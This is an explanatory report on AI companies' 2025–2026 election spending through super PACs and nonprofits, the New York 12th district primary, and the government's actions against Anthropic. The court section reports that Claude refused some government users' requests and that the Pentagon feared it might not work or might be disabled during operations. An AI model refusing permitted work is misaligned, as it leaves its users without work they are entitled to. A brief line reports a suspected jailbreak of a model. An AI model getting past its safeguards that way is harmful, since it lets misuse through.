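AI companies lobbied Congress for a federal moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate stopped it by a vote of 99–1. Eight weeks later, in August 2025, AI executives and investors launched Leading the Future, a fund to influence elections, and said it had more than $100 million. It would back friendly candidates from both parties in federal and state races and oppose politicians who wanted tougher AI laws, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*. By June 2026, the fund and its opponents had helped make a Democratic primary in Manhattan one of the most expensive on record.

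### A super PAC, two arms and a nonprofit

Super PACs date from SpeechNow, a 2010 federal appeals court case, according to the LPE Project, a network of legal scholars. A company may not give money to a House candidate, but it can give $10 million to a super PAC to advertise for that candidate, unless the company is a federal contractor. Foreigners may not give to super PACs. Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

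Leading the Future funds two other super PACs, Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. The split lets the same donors advertise in both parties' primaries under names that suit each audience. In Texas, an American Mission ad praised Chris Gober, a Republican candidate, as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune reported that the ad did not mention AI, and neither did most ads by the AI super PACs in the state.

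The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described its job as issue advertising, mainly for federal AI rules over state ones. As a 501(c)(4) group, it does not have to name its donors. According to NOTUS, it can run ads that praise or criticize a candidate's record on AI, and if it avoids phrases like "vote for" or "defeat", it only has to report its total income to the tax authorities once a year. Election work cannot be its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean less than half of its spending. In August 2026 Build American AI had about $50 million in cash and was about to run ads supporting data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

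A nonprofit can also give to a super PAC. The super PAC then lists the nonprofit as its donor, and nobody has to disclose who gave the money to the nonprofit.

### Copying the crypto industry

The founders of Leading the Future modeled it on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent close to $200 million in the 2024 elections. Fairshake supported allies in both parties and attacked a few prominent critics. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and both lost. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, is also a spokesman for Fairshake and once worked for Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. The other leader, Zac Moffatt, runs a Republican consulting firm. Andreessen Horowitz is among the largest donors to both super PACs.

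Fairshake's reputation may be greater than its effect. Porter was running against Adam Schiff, who went on to win the seat, and Brown was a Democrat in a state that had become solidly Republican, so both might have lost anyway. Brown's next campaign is better evidence of Fairshake's influence. He is running for the Senate again in 2026, and his campaign says he will "keep an open mind", Bloomberg Government reported. Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026) found Republicans worried that Fairshake had not said whether it would oppose him this time. Brown may have softened out of fear, or because crypto had become too common to attack. Most Democrats on the Banking Committee still opposed the industry's main bill, voting 9 to 2 against it in May 2026.

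The AI industry also faced harder conditions than crypto had in 2024. Adam Green, who works to elect anti-corruption candidates, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that crypto had succeeded that year as "the only player on the block". Leading the Future had a rival network within months. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded that rival, says AI companies cannot count on a complacent public because everyone has an opinion about AI.

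### How $125 million and $50 million can both be right

In January 2026 Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its FEC filing the same day showed $50.3 million, because the filing covers only the super PAC and the announced total includes the network's nonprofits. Of the amount in the filing, $50 million came from Greg Brockman, Anna Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who each gave $12.5 million. The Brockmans also gave a separate $25 million to Trump's super PAC. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) puts the filings at $50.8 million, and the difference matches a $500,000 gift that the investor Ron Conway made directly to Think Big.

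The filing is more trustworthy because the law requires it and outsiders can read it. Nobody outside the network can check the other $75 million, and some of it was probably pledged rather than paid. The network said it had $70 million in cash at the start of 2026, and its super PACs held almost $50 million of that. If all $125 million had arrived, the network would have had to spend $55 million in its first few months, before most campaigns had begun. By April the claimed total had risen by only about $15 million, to more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), even though Leading the Future alone had collected $25 million in the first quarter. If the $125 million already included pledges, that would explain both gaps.

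All of that $25 million came from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. By April they had provided about $50 million of the roughly $75 million the super PAC had reported, and the Brockmans had provided most of the rest. The AI developers themselves played a small role, and the published lists of main donors include OpenAI's president but not OpenAI. Much of what the press calls OpenAI's political money comes from Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor that also owns stakes in many smaller technology companies.

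### Meta's committees in the states

Meta set up its own committees for state elections. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* describes four super PACs, including Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats. They began with Texas, where Meta is building three AI data centers, and with at least four legislative races in Illinois. Republican strategist Brian Baker runs another Meta committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, with help from a Democratic consulting firm, according to Quartz. Google and Meta are also funding a committee for California's legislative races.

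State races make sense for a company that dislikes state laws, since a sum that would hardly matter in a US Senate race can dominate a state legislative race. But the $65 million is a budget, not a total of money spent. Meta had put a little over $1.2 million into the Texas primaries by March 2026, and ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* page lists $2.8 million received and $1.4 million spent by that committee.

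### Public First and Anthropic's restricted gifts

Public First, the rival network, has the same structure. A nonprofit, Public First Action, works with three super PACs: Public First for both parties, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, and Defending Our Values for Republicans. The network wants states to keep their power over AI, developers of advanced models to disclose more, and whistleblowers to have legal protection.

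Its best-known donor is Anthropic, which announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to groups on the other side. Many journalists concluded that Anthropic was paying for campaign ads. In April, Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reported that the company had barred its gift from being used to influence federal elections. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had mentioned this limit, and Anthropic disclosed it only when Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. When Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, it said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate.

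Transformer argued that the silence had helped Public First, because politicians and donors thought it was much stronger than it was. The restriction also limits the network less than it seems to. Election work must stay below half of a nonprofit's spending, so if Public First Action spent Anthropic's first $20 million on public education, it could spend nearly $20 million of other donors' money on elections. Anthropic's gift could therefore allow more election spending without paying for any campaign ads, although no public evidence shows that the group was close to its limit. Education can also look a lot like campaigning. One Public First Action ad said that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards.

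At the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so about $60 million came from donors the group does not name. Carson has said these donors include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

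Public First, which campaigns for AI companies to be more transparent, was less open than its opponent, Leading the Future, about who paid for its election ads. The Public First super PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, including $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. It passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, which received nearly $10 million more from Public First's nonprofit, so a voter could trace only about a quarter of that money to named people. Leading the Future's super PACs got almost all their money from donors they named.

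Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome too. It says that the rules it supports would bring more scrutiny to itself and should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. Such rules would do little to keep out start-ups, but they could still benefit Anthropic if its direct competitors had to change more than it did. In April the company set up a conventional political committee, AnthroPAC, which can give directly to candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that employees fund the committee and may each give up to $5,000 a year.

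### How unspent money can influence legislators

A large fund can affect how legislators behave before it buys any ads. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) argues that most of the pressure comes from money that is never given. A politician may support an industry's policy to stop it from funding her opponent, so the visible donations reflect only a small part of the industry's influence. Chamon and Kaplan use this to explain why the sugar industry's political committees gave only $2.8 million in the 1997–98 election cycle, although the federal sugar program was worth more than $1 billion to American producers in 1998.

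Suppose an industry offers a candidate $2,000 for her support and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses. Refusing would lose her $2,000 and give her opponent $10,000, a swing of $12,000. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, the offer therefore influences her as much as a $12,000 gift would, though the industry spends only a sixth of that. The model predicts that an industry will rarely give to both candidates in a race. It also predicts that donations will go mostly to candidates who are likely to win easily, because in a close race the threat alone secures support from both sides. Donations to House candidates from 1984 to 1990 fit both predictions. Chamon and Kaplan also concluded that the 2010 rulings allowing unlimited independent spending must have increased interest groups' influence, even if the largest groups spent less.

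Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, its only target. At that price, $100 million would pay for about 12 such campaigns, enough to attack around 2 percent of the 535 voting members of Congress. But the fund can choose the ones who lead. If 30 members were considering sponsoring a strict AI bill, and each expected the fund to attack 12 of them at random, each would face a 40 percent chance of being a target. If 300 members signed the bill, the chance would fall to 4 percent. The threat is therefore strongest against the first few sponsors and weak against a large coalition like the one that removed the moratorium.

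Campaigns also vary in cost. One as large as Fairshake's against Brown would use up 40 percent of the $100 million. American Mission spent about $747,000 on Gober's behalf and accounted for nearly half of all the advertising for him. The fund can keep any unspent money for the next election. Fairshake had $64 million left over from 2024, according to the researcher Molly White.

Chamon and Kaplan's theory fits the AI industry less well than the sugar industry. It assumes that candidates believe the threat, but a new fund has to prove that it will carry one out, which gives it a reason to spend millions on a single state legislator. The model also has only one interest group, so no rival can defend the target. Finally, candidates in the model lose some votes by giving in to the industry. That loss is small for sugar, which few voters think about, but it could be large for AI if voters start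 to care about it.

### What campaign advertising does to votes

The threat is frightening only if advertising can cost a politician votes. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, door-to-door visits and advertising, and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's votes in general elections was zero. In the earlier experiments, contact during the last two months of the campaign shifted the vote by 0.13 percentage points, or about one in every 800 voters reached. Contact months before the election often changed people's minds when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect wore off by election day.

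Kalla and Broockman attribute this to party labels. By November most voters know which party they prefer and have heard the arguments, so they learn little from another leaflet. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so the label does not help voters choose. The average effect in primaries was much larger, at 4.5 points, but it came from only seven estimates and its margin of error ran from −1.4 to 10.4 points, so the true effect could be zero. Ballot measures also lack party labels, and the evidence of an effect there is stronger. The estimate was 3.2 points, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 5.0.

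These results apply only loosely to super PACs. None of the primary experiments tested television ads, and the largest effect came from candidates knocking on doors themselves, which a super PAC cannot arrange. The experiments also compared voters a campaign had contacted with voters it had not, so they could not detect an attack's effect on news coverage or the target's fundraising.

Still, the research suggests that a fund should spend in primaries, particularly for safe seats, where the primary decides who goes to Congress, and the AI networks did so. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept. In Texas, American Mission focused on open seats and helped three Republicans win nominations in crowded fields. Brian Roberts of the University of Texas told the Tribune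 that the aim there was "to elect kindred spirits", not to convert doubters. He added that new members may have little say over which policies Congress adopts.

A high success rate would be weak evidence of the funds' influence. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, points out in Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) that AI committees mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway. The New York primary is more informative because the two sides fought each other there.

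### The race in New York's 12th district

New York's 12th congressional district runs through Manhattan from 14th Street to the top of Central Park. It is so Democratic that the party's primary effectively chooses the member of Congress. The seat was open in 2026 because Jerry Nadler was retiring.

Alex Bores, then a state assembly member, entered the race in October 2025. He has a graduate degree in computer science and had worked at Palantir, which he says he left over its work on immigration enforcement. He was a lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier developers. As a candidate he proposed mandatory reporting and independent safety tests for frontier models, and government contingency plans that might include a way to shut AI down in a catastrophe. In April 2026 he also proposed a tax on AI use and on shares in frontier developers, to fund payments to people who lose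 work to AI.

Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would oppose Bores, before Governor Hochul had signed the RAISE Act. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that the network said it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. One early ad warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". The network also attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is one of its donors. An attack on AI regulation itself would have been hard to sell to voters, since 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act in a June 2025 poll cited in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount to Tank This NY Democrat*.

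By March 2026 the fund had spent $1.95 million against Bores, and Public First's network had spent $602,208 for him. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported a poll supplied by each side. Bores led with 20 percent in Public First's poll but had 11 percent in Leading the Future's, behind two other candidates. After that, spending for Bores grew much faster than spending against him. The table shows the final amounts reported in Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*.

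| Committee | Main backers | Side | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, the Brockmans | Against Bores | More than $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy | Public First network | For Bores | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC | AI workers and people with links to AI safety groups | For Bores | $2.5 million |

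Published totals for the race differ because they cover different committees. Sledge's $21.3 million counts only the Leading the Future and Public First networks, the first two rows of the table. Adding Larsen's committee and DREAM NYC brings the total to more than $27 million, of which more than $19 million was for Bores. *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report published by WYSU, gives more than $23 million for groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That implies about $15 million for Bores and would fit a count that included DREAM NYC but left out Larsen's committee. The report's figure of more than $29 million for all AI and technology groups probably includes committees that Transformer did not count.

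Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have paid for an ad in the race, though the press described it as a fight between them. OpenAI is not among the fund's listed donors, and Anthropic had barred the use of its gift in elections. The money came from the two companies' executives, employees and investors, and from donors to Public First Action whose names are not public.

On June 23 Bores lost to another assembly member, Micah Lasher, 39 percent to 35. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with about 10 percent. But Lasher was not an ally of Leading the Future. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a national moratorium on building data centers, limits on the government's use of AI for mass surveillance, and wage insurance for workers. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies", "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

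### Did the money defeat Bores?

Lasher was the favorite before Leading the Future spent anything. When it entered the race in November, his odds on the prediction market Kalshi were 61 percent and Bores's were 10 percent. Hochul endorsed Lasher, and so did Nadler, whom he had once worked for. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to support him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Much of the debate was about Israel, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). AI mattered less to voters than the spending suggests. It ranked 29th among 39 issues in a national survey by Blue Rose Research, which Rogelberg cites.

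Bores gained ground while the fund was attacking him. He trailed by nine points in an independent poll in April and by four points or less in polls in May. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous. Calvin has an interest in this account, but the betting odds partly support it. On the eve of the vote, Bores's chance of winning on Kalshi had risen to 31 percent and Lasher's to 68 percent, so both had gained from the decline of the other candidates. Leading the Future did not claim credit for the result.

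This doesn't prove that the attack ads failed. They may have cost Bores votes while the news coverage and the $19 million spent for him gained him more. He lost by four points, about the average effect that Kalla and Broockman found in primaries, but that average is too uncertain to show whether either side's ads mattered. Without the attacks, Bores might have had less money and attention and lost by more. He might also have done worse if nobody had defended him. His supporters outspent the fund by more than two to one and he still lost, so the race is also weak evidence for the power of their money.

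The effect on policy was small in any case, because the district elected another supporter of AI regulation. Leading the Future's choice of target fits the theory of deterrence. It spent against the man who had led the effort to pass the law, but spent nothing against Lasher, who had also voted for it and put his name to it.

### Whether other lawmakers were frightened

Bores's team believed the fund wanted to warn every member of Congress against regulating AI. Kovacevich and White, who disagree about much else in technology policy, both think much of the spending is meant as a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future says instead that it aims to build a coalition for a national framework.

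By the end of June 2026, there were few signs that the super PACs had scared politicians away from regulating AI. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the Utah Senate. He had campaigned against AI super PACs and promised to continue his work on AI policy. But legislators who were deterred from writing a bill would have no reason to announce it.

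Bores's defenders could not easily do the same for another legislator. At the end of June, Public First's three super PACs had about $2.1 million in cash between them, while Leading the Future's main super PAC had $31.5 million. Public First Action's undisclosed funds could narrow that gap, though the law limits how much of them it can spend on elections. Bores also had a rich district, national press coverage and a computer scientist's knowledge of the subject. A state senator in a less prominent race could not expect $19 million of help, and far less than $8 million of attack ads could be enough to defeat them.

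## 2026: the government acts against the developers themselves

The super PACs spent their money on lawmakers, but in 2026 the federal government took its harshest actions against a frontier developer without a new law. The Pentagon shut Anthropic out of military work in the spring, and in June the Commerce Department made the company withdraw its two most advanced models. That same month, OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the government's request.

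### Anthropic's two conditions

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since 2024. The Pentagon's version had looser terms than the public one. Officials could use it for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and strikes without a human decision. The Pentagon raised no security objection to these terms at first. It gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it a contract in July 2025. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

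That fall the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule them out. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, thought the company was asking for a say in military operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception.

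On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and shut it out of defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits on its use. The threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

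Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time.

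### What the ban cost

Agencies from the Treasury to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dropped Claude within days. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic about the ban, and one partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model. Anthropic's executives estimated that the full ban could cut the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin suspended the ban on March 26, before that estimate could be tested.

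A narrower exclusion survived when the federal appeals court in Washington refused on April 8 to suspend it while the case continued. The court described the danger to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Defense contractors could therefore use Claude in their other business but not in their work for the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

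By September Anthropic's reported valuation had passed $900 billion. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) recounts that the appeals judges mentioned this when they doubted that the label had damaged the company's reputation. The rising valuation shows that the government did not cripple Anthropic, but it does not show how much business the company lost. A smaller contractor that depended on military work might not have survived the same label.

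### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws at once. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, because Congress sends disputes under the newer law straight to the appeals court in Washington.

| | Section 3252 (enacted after a 2010 Senate report) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
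| What the person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

In the California case, the government's written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government backed away from that claim after Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the model has been handed over for military use. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what Michael called the company's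 "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Lin did not believe that officials feared sabotage. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Agencies also kept working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing and misused Section 3252. She canceled the designation, made her injunction permanent and refused the government a short delay, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). The Pentagon could still buy AI from other companies.

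Four weeks later Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the other designation in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude under Section 4713 when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. Claude had already refused some requests from government users, and a dispute over an overseas military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin had given both episodes less weight. The refusals she examined came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude used at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to the operation.

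Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the neighboring words "sabotage" and "maliciously" and concluded that it covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that under a broader reading, any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction the secretary dislikes must give way or risk being designated a national security threat. Her reading better explains why Congress listed sabotage and malice, but the majority's better fits the phrase "any person", where the older law uses "an adversary".

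The courts also disagreed about motive, although they worked from almost the same timeline. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and had still won a Pentagon contract (reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). He noted that the department acted only when Amodei refused its terms. Lin observed that the restrictions were old too, and that officials had praised Claude for two years while the restrictions were in force. In her view, the new factor was Amodei's public criticism.

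Amodei refused the terms and criticized them in the same statement, so timing cannot show which of the two the government was responding to. The scope of the punishment is better evidence. His refusal explains why the Pentagon would want Claude out of its systems, but not why the housing finance regulator had to drop Claude or why a defense contractor could not use it for unrelated work. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion, so each court may have been right about the action it was judging.

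### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's policy argument is about the chain of command. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, made a moderate version of it in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a response to Lin's ruling. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. The argument is serious because voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but cannot remove Amodei, and a commander cannot easily plan around a system that might refuse an order.

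The argument justifies ending a contract, though, which Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals judges the government could simply not buy Claude if the model did not suit it.

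Anthropic's position also has a weakness. If surveillance law is out of date, a condition in one company's contract is a poor fix, because the Pentagon can use a rival's model for the same purpose. Only Congress can set a limit that applies to every supplier.

Much of the industry took Anthropic's side. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from four trade associations, including CCIA and TechNet, and from employees of OpenAI and Google. Retired military leaders and 149 former judges also backed the company. The court accepted only one outside brief for the government, Thayer's. Judges do not answer to lobbyists, but these briefs show that the exclusion alarmed companies well beyond Anthropic.

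They had reason to worry. Under the majority's reading, National Law Review notes, the government could call a software supplier a risk because the supplier can cut off customers who do not pay. The designation also stayed in force despite Lin's ruling because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) puts it, the government "only had to win once".

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

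### The June order on early access to models

While the Pentagon case was in court, the White House was working out how to see new models before the public did. On June 2 Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It tells agencies to strengthen their own cybersecurity and sets up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government up to 30 days before release (Duque, 2026, *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing*). Anthropic and OpenAI had already been giving a Commerce Department testing center early access to their models since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

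*Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a critic of the order, compares the final text with a leaked draft and finds almost no important change except the shorter review period that Sacks had won. If that is right, Sacks, one of the industry's best-connected allies, could not stop the government from setting up a review.

Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that Trump could not have imposed compulsory licensing through the order anyway, because it invokes no statute that would allow it. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department found another way to stop a release.

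### How export law reached AI models

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter ordering Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In response, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, probably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

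The department relied on export powers that the executive already had. They work in four steps:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive restrict exports of goods, software and technology for reasons of national security. Officials, not Congress, decide which items need a license.
- The rules define exports broadly. If a company in California shares controlled technology with a foreign engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's country. Lawyers call it a "deemed export".
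- The department does not have to publish a general rule. It can send one company an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that a particular item now needs a license. It had used such letters to restrict Nvidia's chip sales.
- The act exempts these decisions from the usual duty to consult the public and from the ordinary route for challenging an agency in court, though a company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution.

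Lutnick's broad reading of the law is doubtful. Someone who asks Claude a question over the internet receives an answer, not a copy of the model, and Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to model access. The department withdrew the order after 18 days, before a court could settle the question.

The department's reasons are also unclear, because it never published the letter. The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026) reports that officials believed someone had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards, but that the letter contained no details. On June 26 the department let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30,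 after Anthropic had added safeguards. Anthropic restored both models the next day.

OpenAI avoided an order of this kind by cooperating. Also on June 26, it confirmed that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of organizations vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. Anthropic had just lost the use of its best products overnight, so OpenAI would have had good reason to agree even if no official threatened it.

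### Whether this amounts to licensing

Lawfare, a site on law and national security, described the outcome in October 2026 as a "de facto" licensing system, one that exists in practice though no law creates it. The article's title, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, suggests that outsiders know little about the system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and reports that the administration finalized its framework in early August without publishing it.

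The label fits the events of June, when the government kept finished models off the open market until it was satisfied. But two episodes within a month do not prove that every advanced model now needs permission. To know that, outsiders would have to see the framework or learn what happens to a company that releases a model without going through it.

In one respect the arrangement is worse for developers than a good licensing law, which would tell a company what standard its model must meet, how soon officials must decide and where to appeal. Anthropic asked for something like this in June. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". No such statute existed, so Anthropic had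 no published standard to cite when the letter arrived.

Publishing a detailed account of which abilities worry the government could help people who want to misuse them. But officials could keep test questions classified and still publish deadlines, appeal rights and the kinds of model covered. Without that information, outsiders cannot check whether companies with similar models get similar treatment. The James Madison Institute had warned in May that a choke point of this sort would "inevitably become a tool of political power" for later administrations.

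### Why Anthropic fared worse than OpenAI

In an internal memo that The Information published in March, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept to its red lines. Some of the facts fit a political explanation. Trump attacked the company's politics when he announced the ban, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had donated to Trump's super PAC five months earlier.

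Anthropic's conduct explains the start of the dispute better than its politics do. Its politics were the same in July 2025, when it won its Pentagon contract. They also did not stop White House officials from meeting Amodei on April 17, 2026, for talks that Anthropic called productive, or the National Security Agency from reportedly using Mythos. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and the Pentagon acted when Anthropic's deadline ran out. Trump's hostility and the wish to make an example of the company are more plausible reasons for the government-wide ban, which Anthropic's conduct does not explain.

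The June restrictions followed a different pattern. The Commerce Department restricted only Anthropic's two most capable models, and it also restrained OpenAI despite Brockman's donation. This suggests that officials were reacting to what the models could do. Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request, but that may reflect timing more than favoritism, since Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not. The earlier quarrel could still have made officials quicker to compel Anthropic, which is hard to rule out because the letter is unpublished.

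Lobbying explains little of the difference. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, about 60 percent more than OpenAI, and fared much worse, though the Pentagon dispute drove some of that spending. The amount was also small relative to the potential loss. If the full ban would have cost Anthropic $2 billion, six months of lobbying would have paid for itself by cutting the chance of that loss by just 0.2 percentage points.

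The Commerce Department reportedly relented because of the new safeguards, and there is no public evidence that lobbying persuaded it. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic remained in place after three quarters of record lobbying spending by the company. Anthropic's clearest victory over the government in 2026 came in Judge Lin's court.

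## June to November 2026: public stakes, nationalization and a proposed ban

In June 2026, while the Commerce Department was deciding who could use Anthropic's newest models, the president, a left-wing senator and OpenAI's chief executive were each discussing whether the public should own part of the AI companies. Two years earlier, it was mostly AI specialists who were interested in the idea of a government takeover. By the end of September, TIME was asking Trump whether he would nationalize the labs.

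### The Intel precedent

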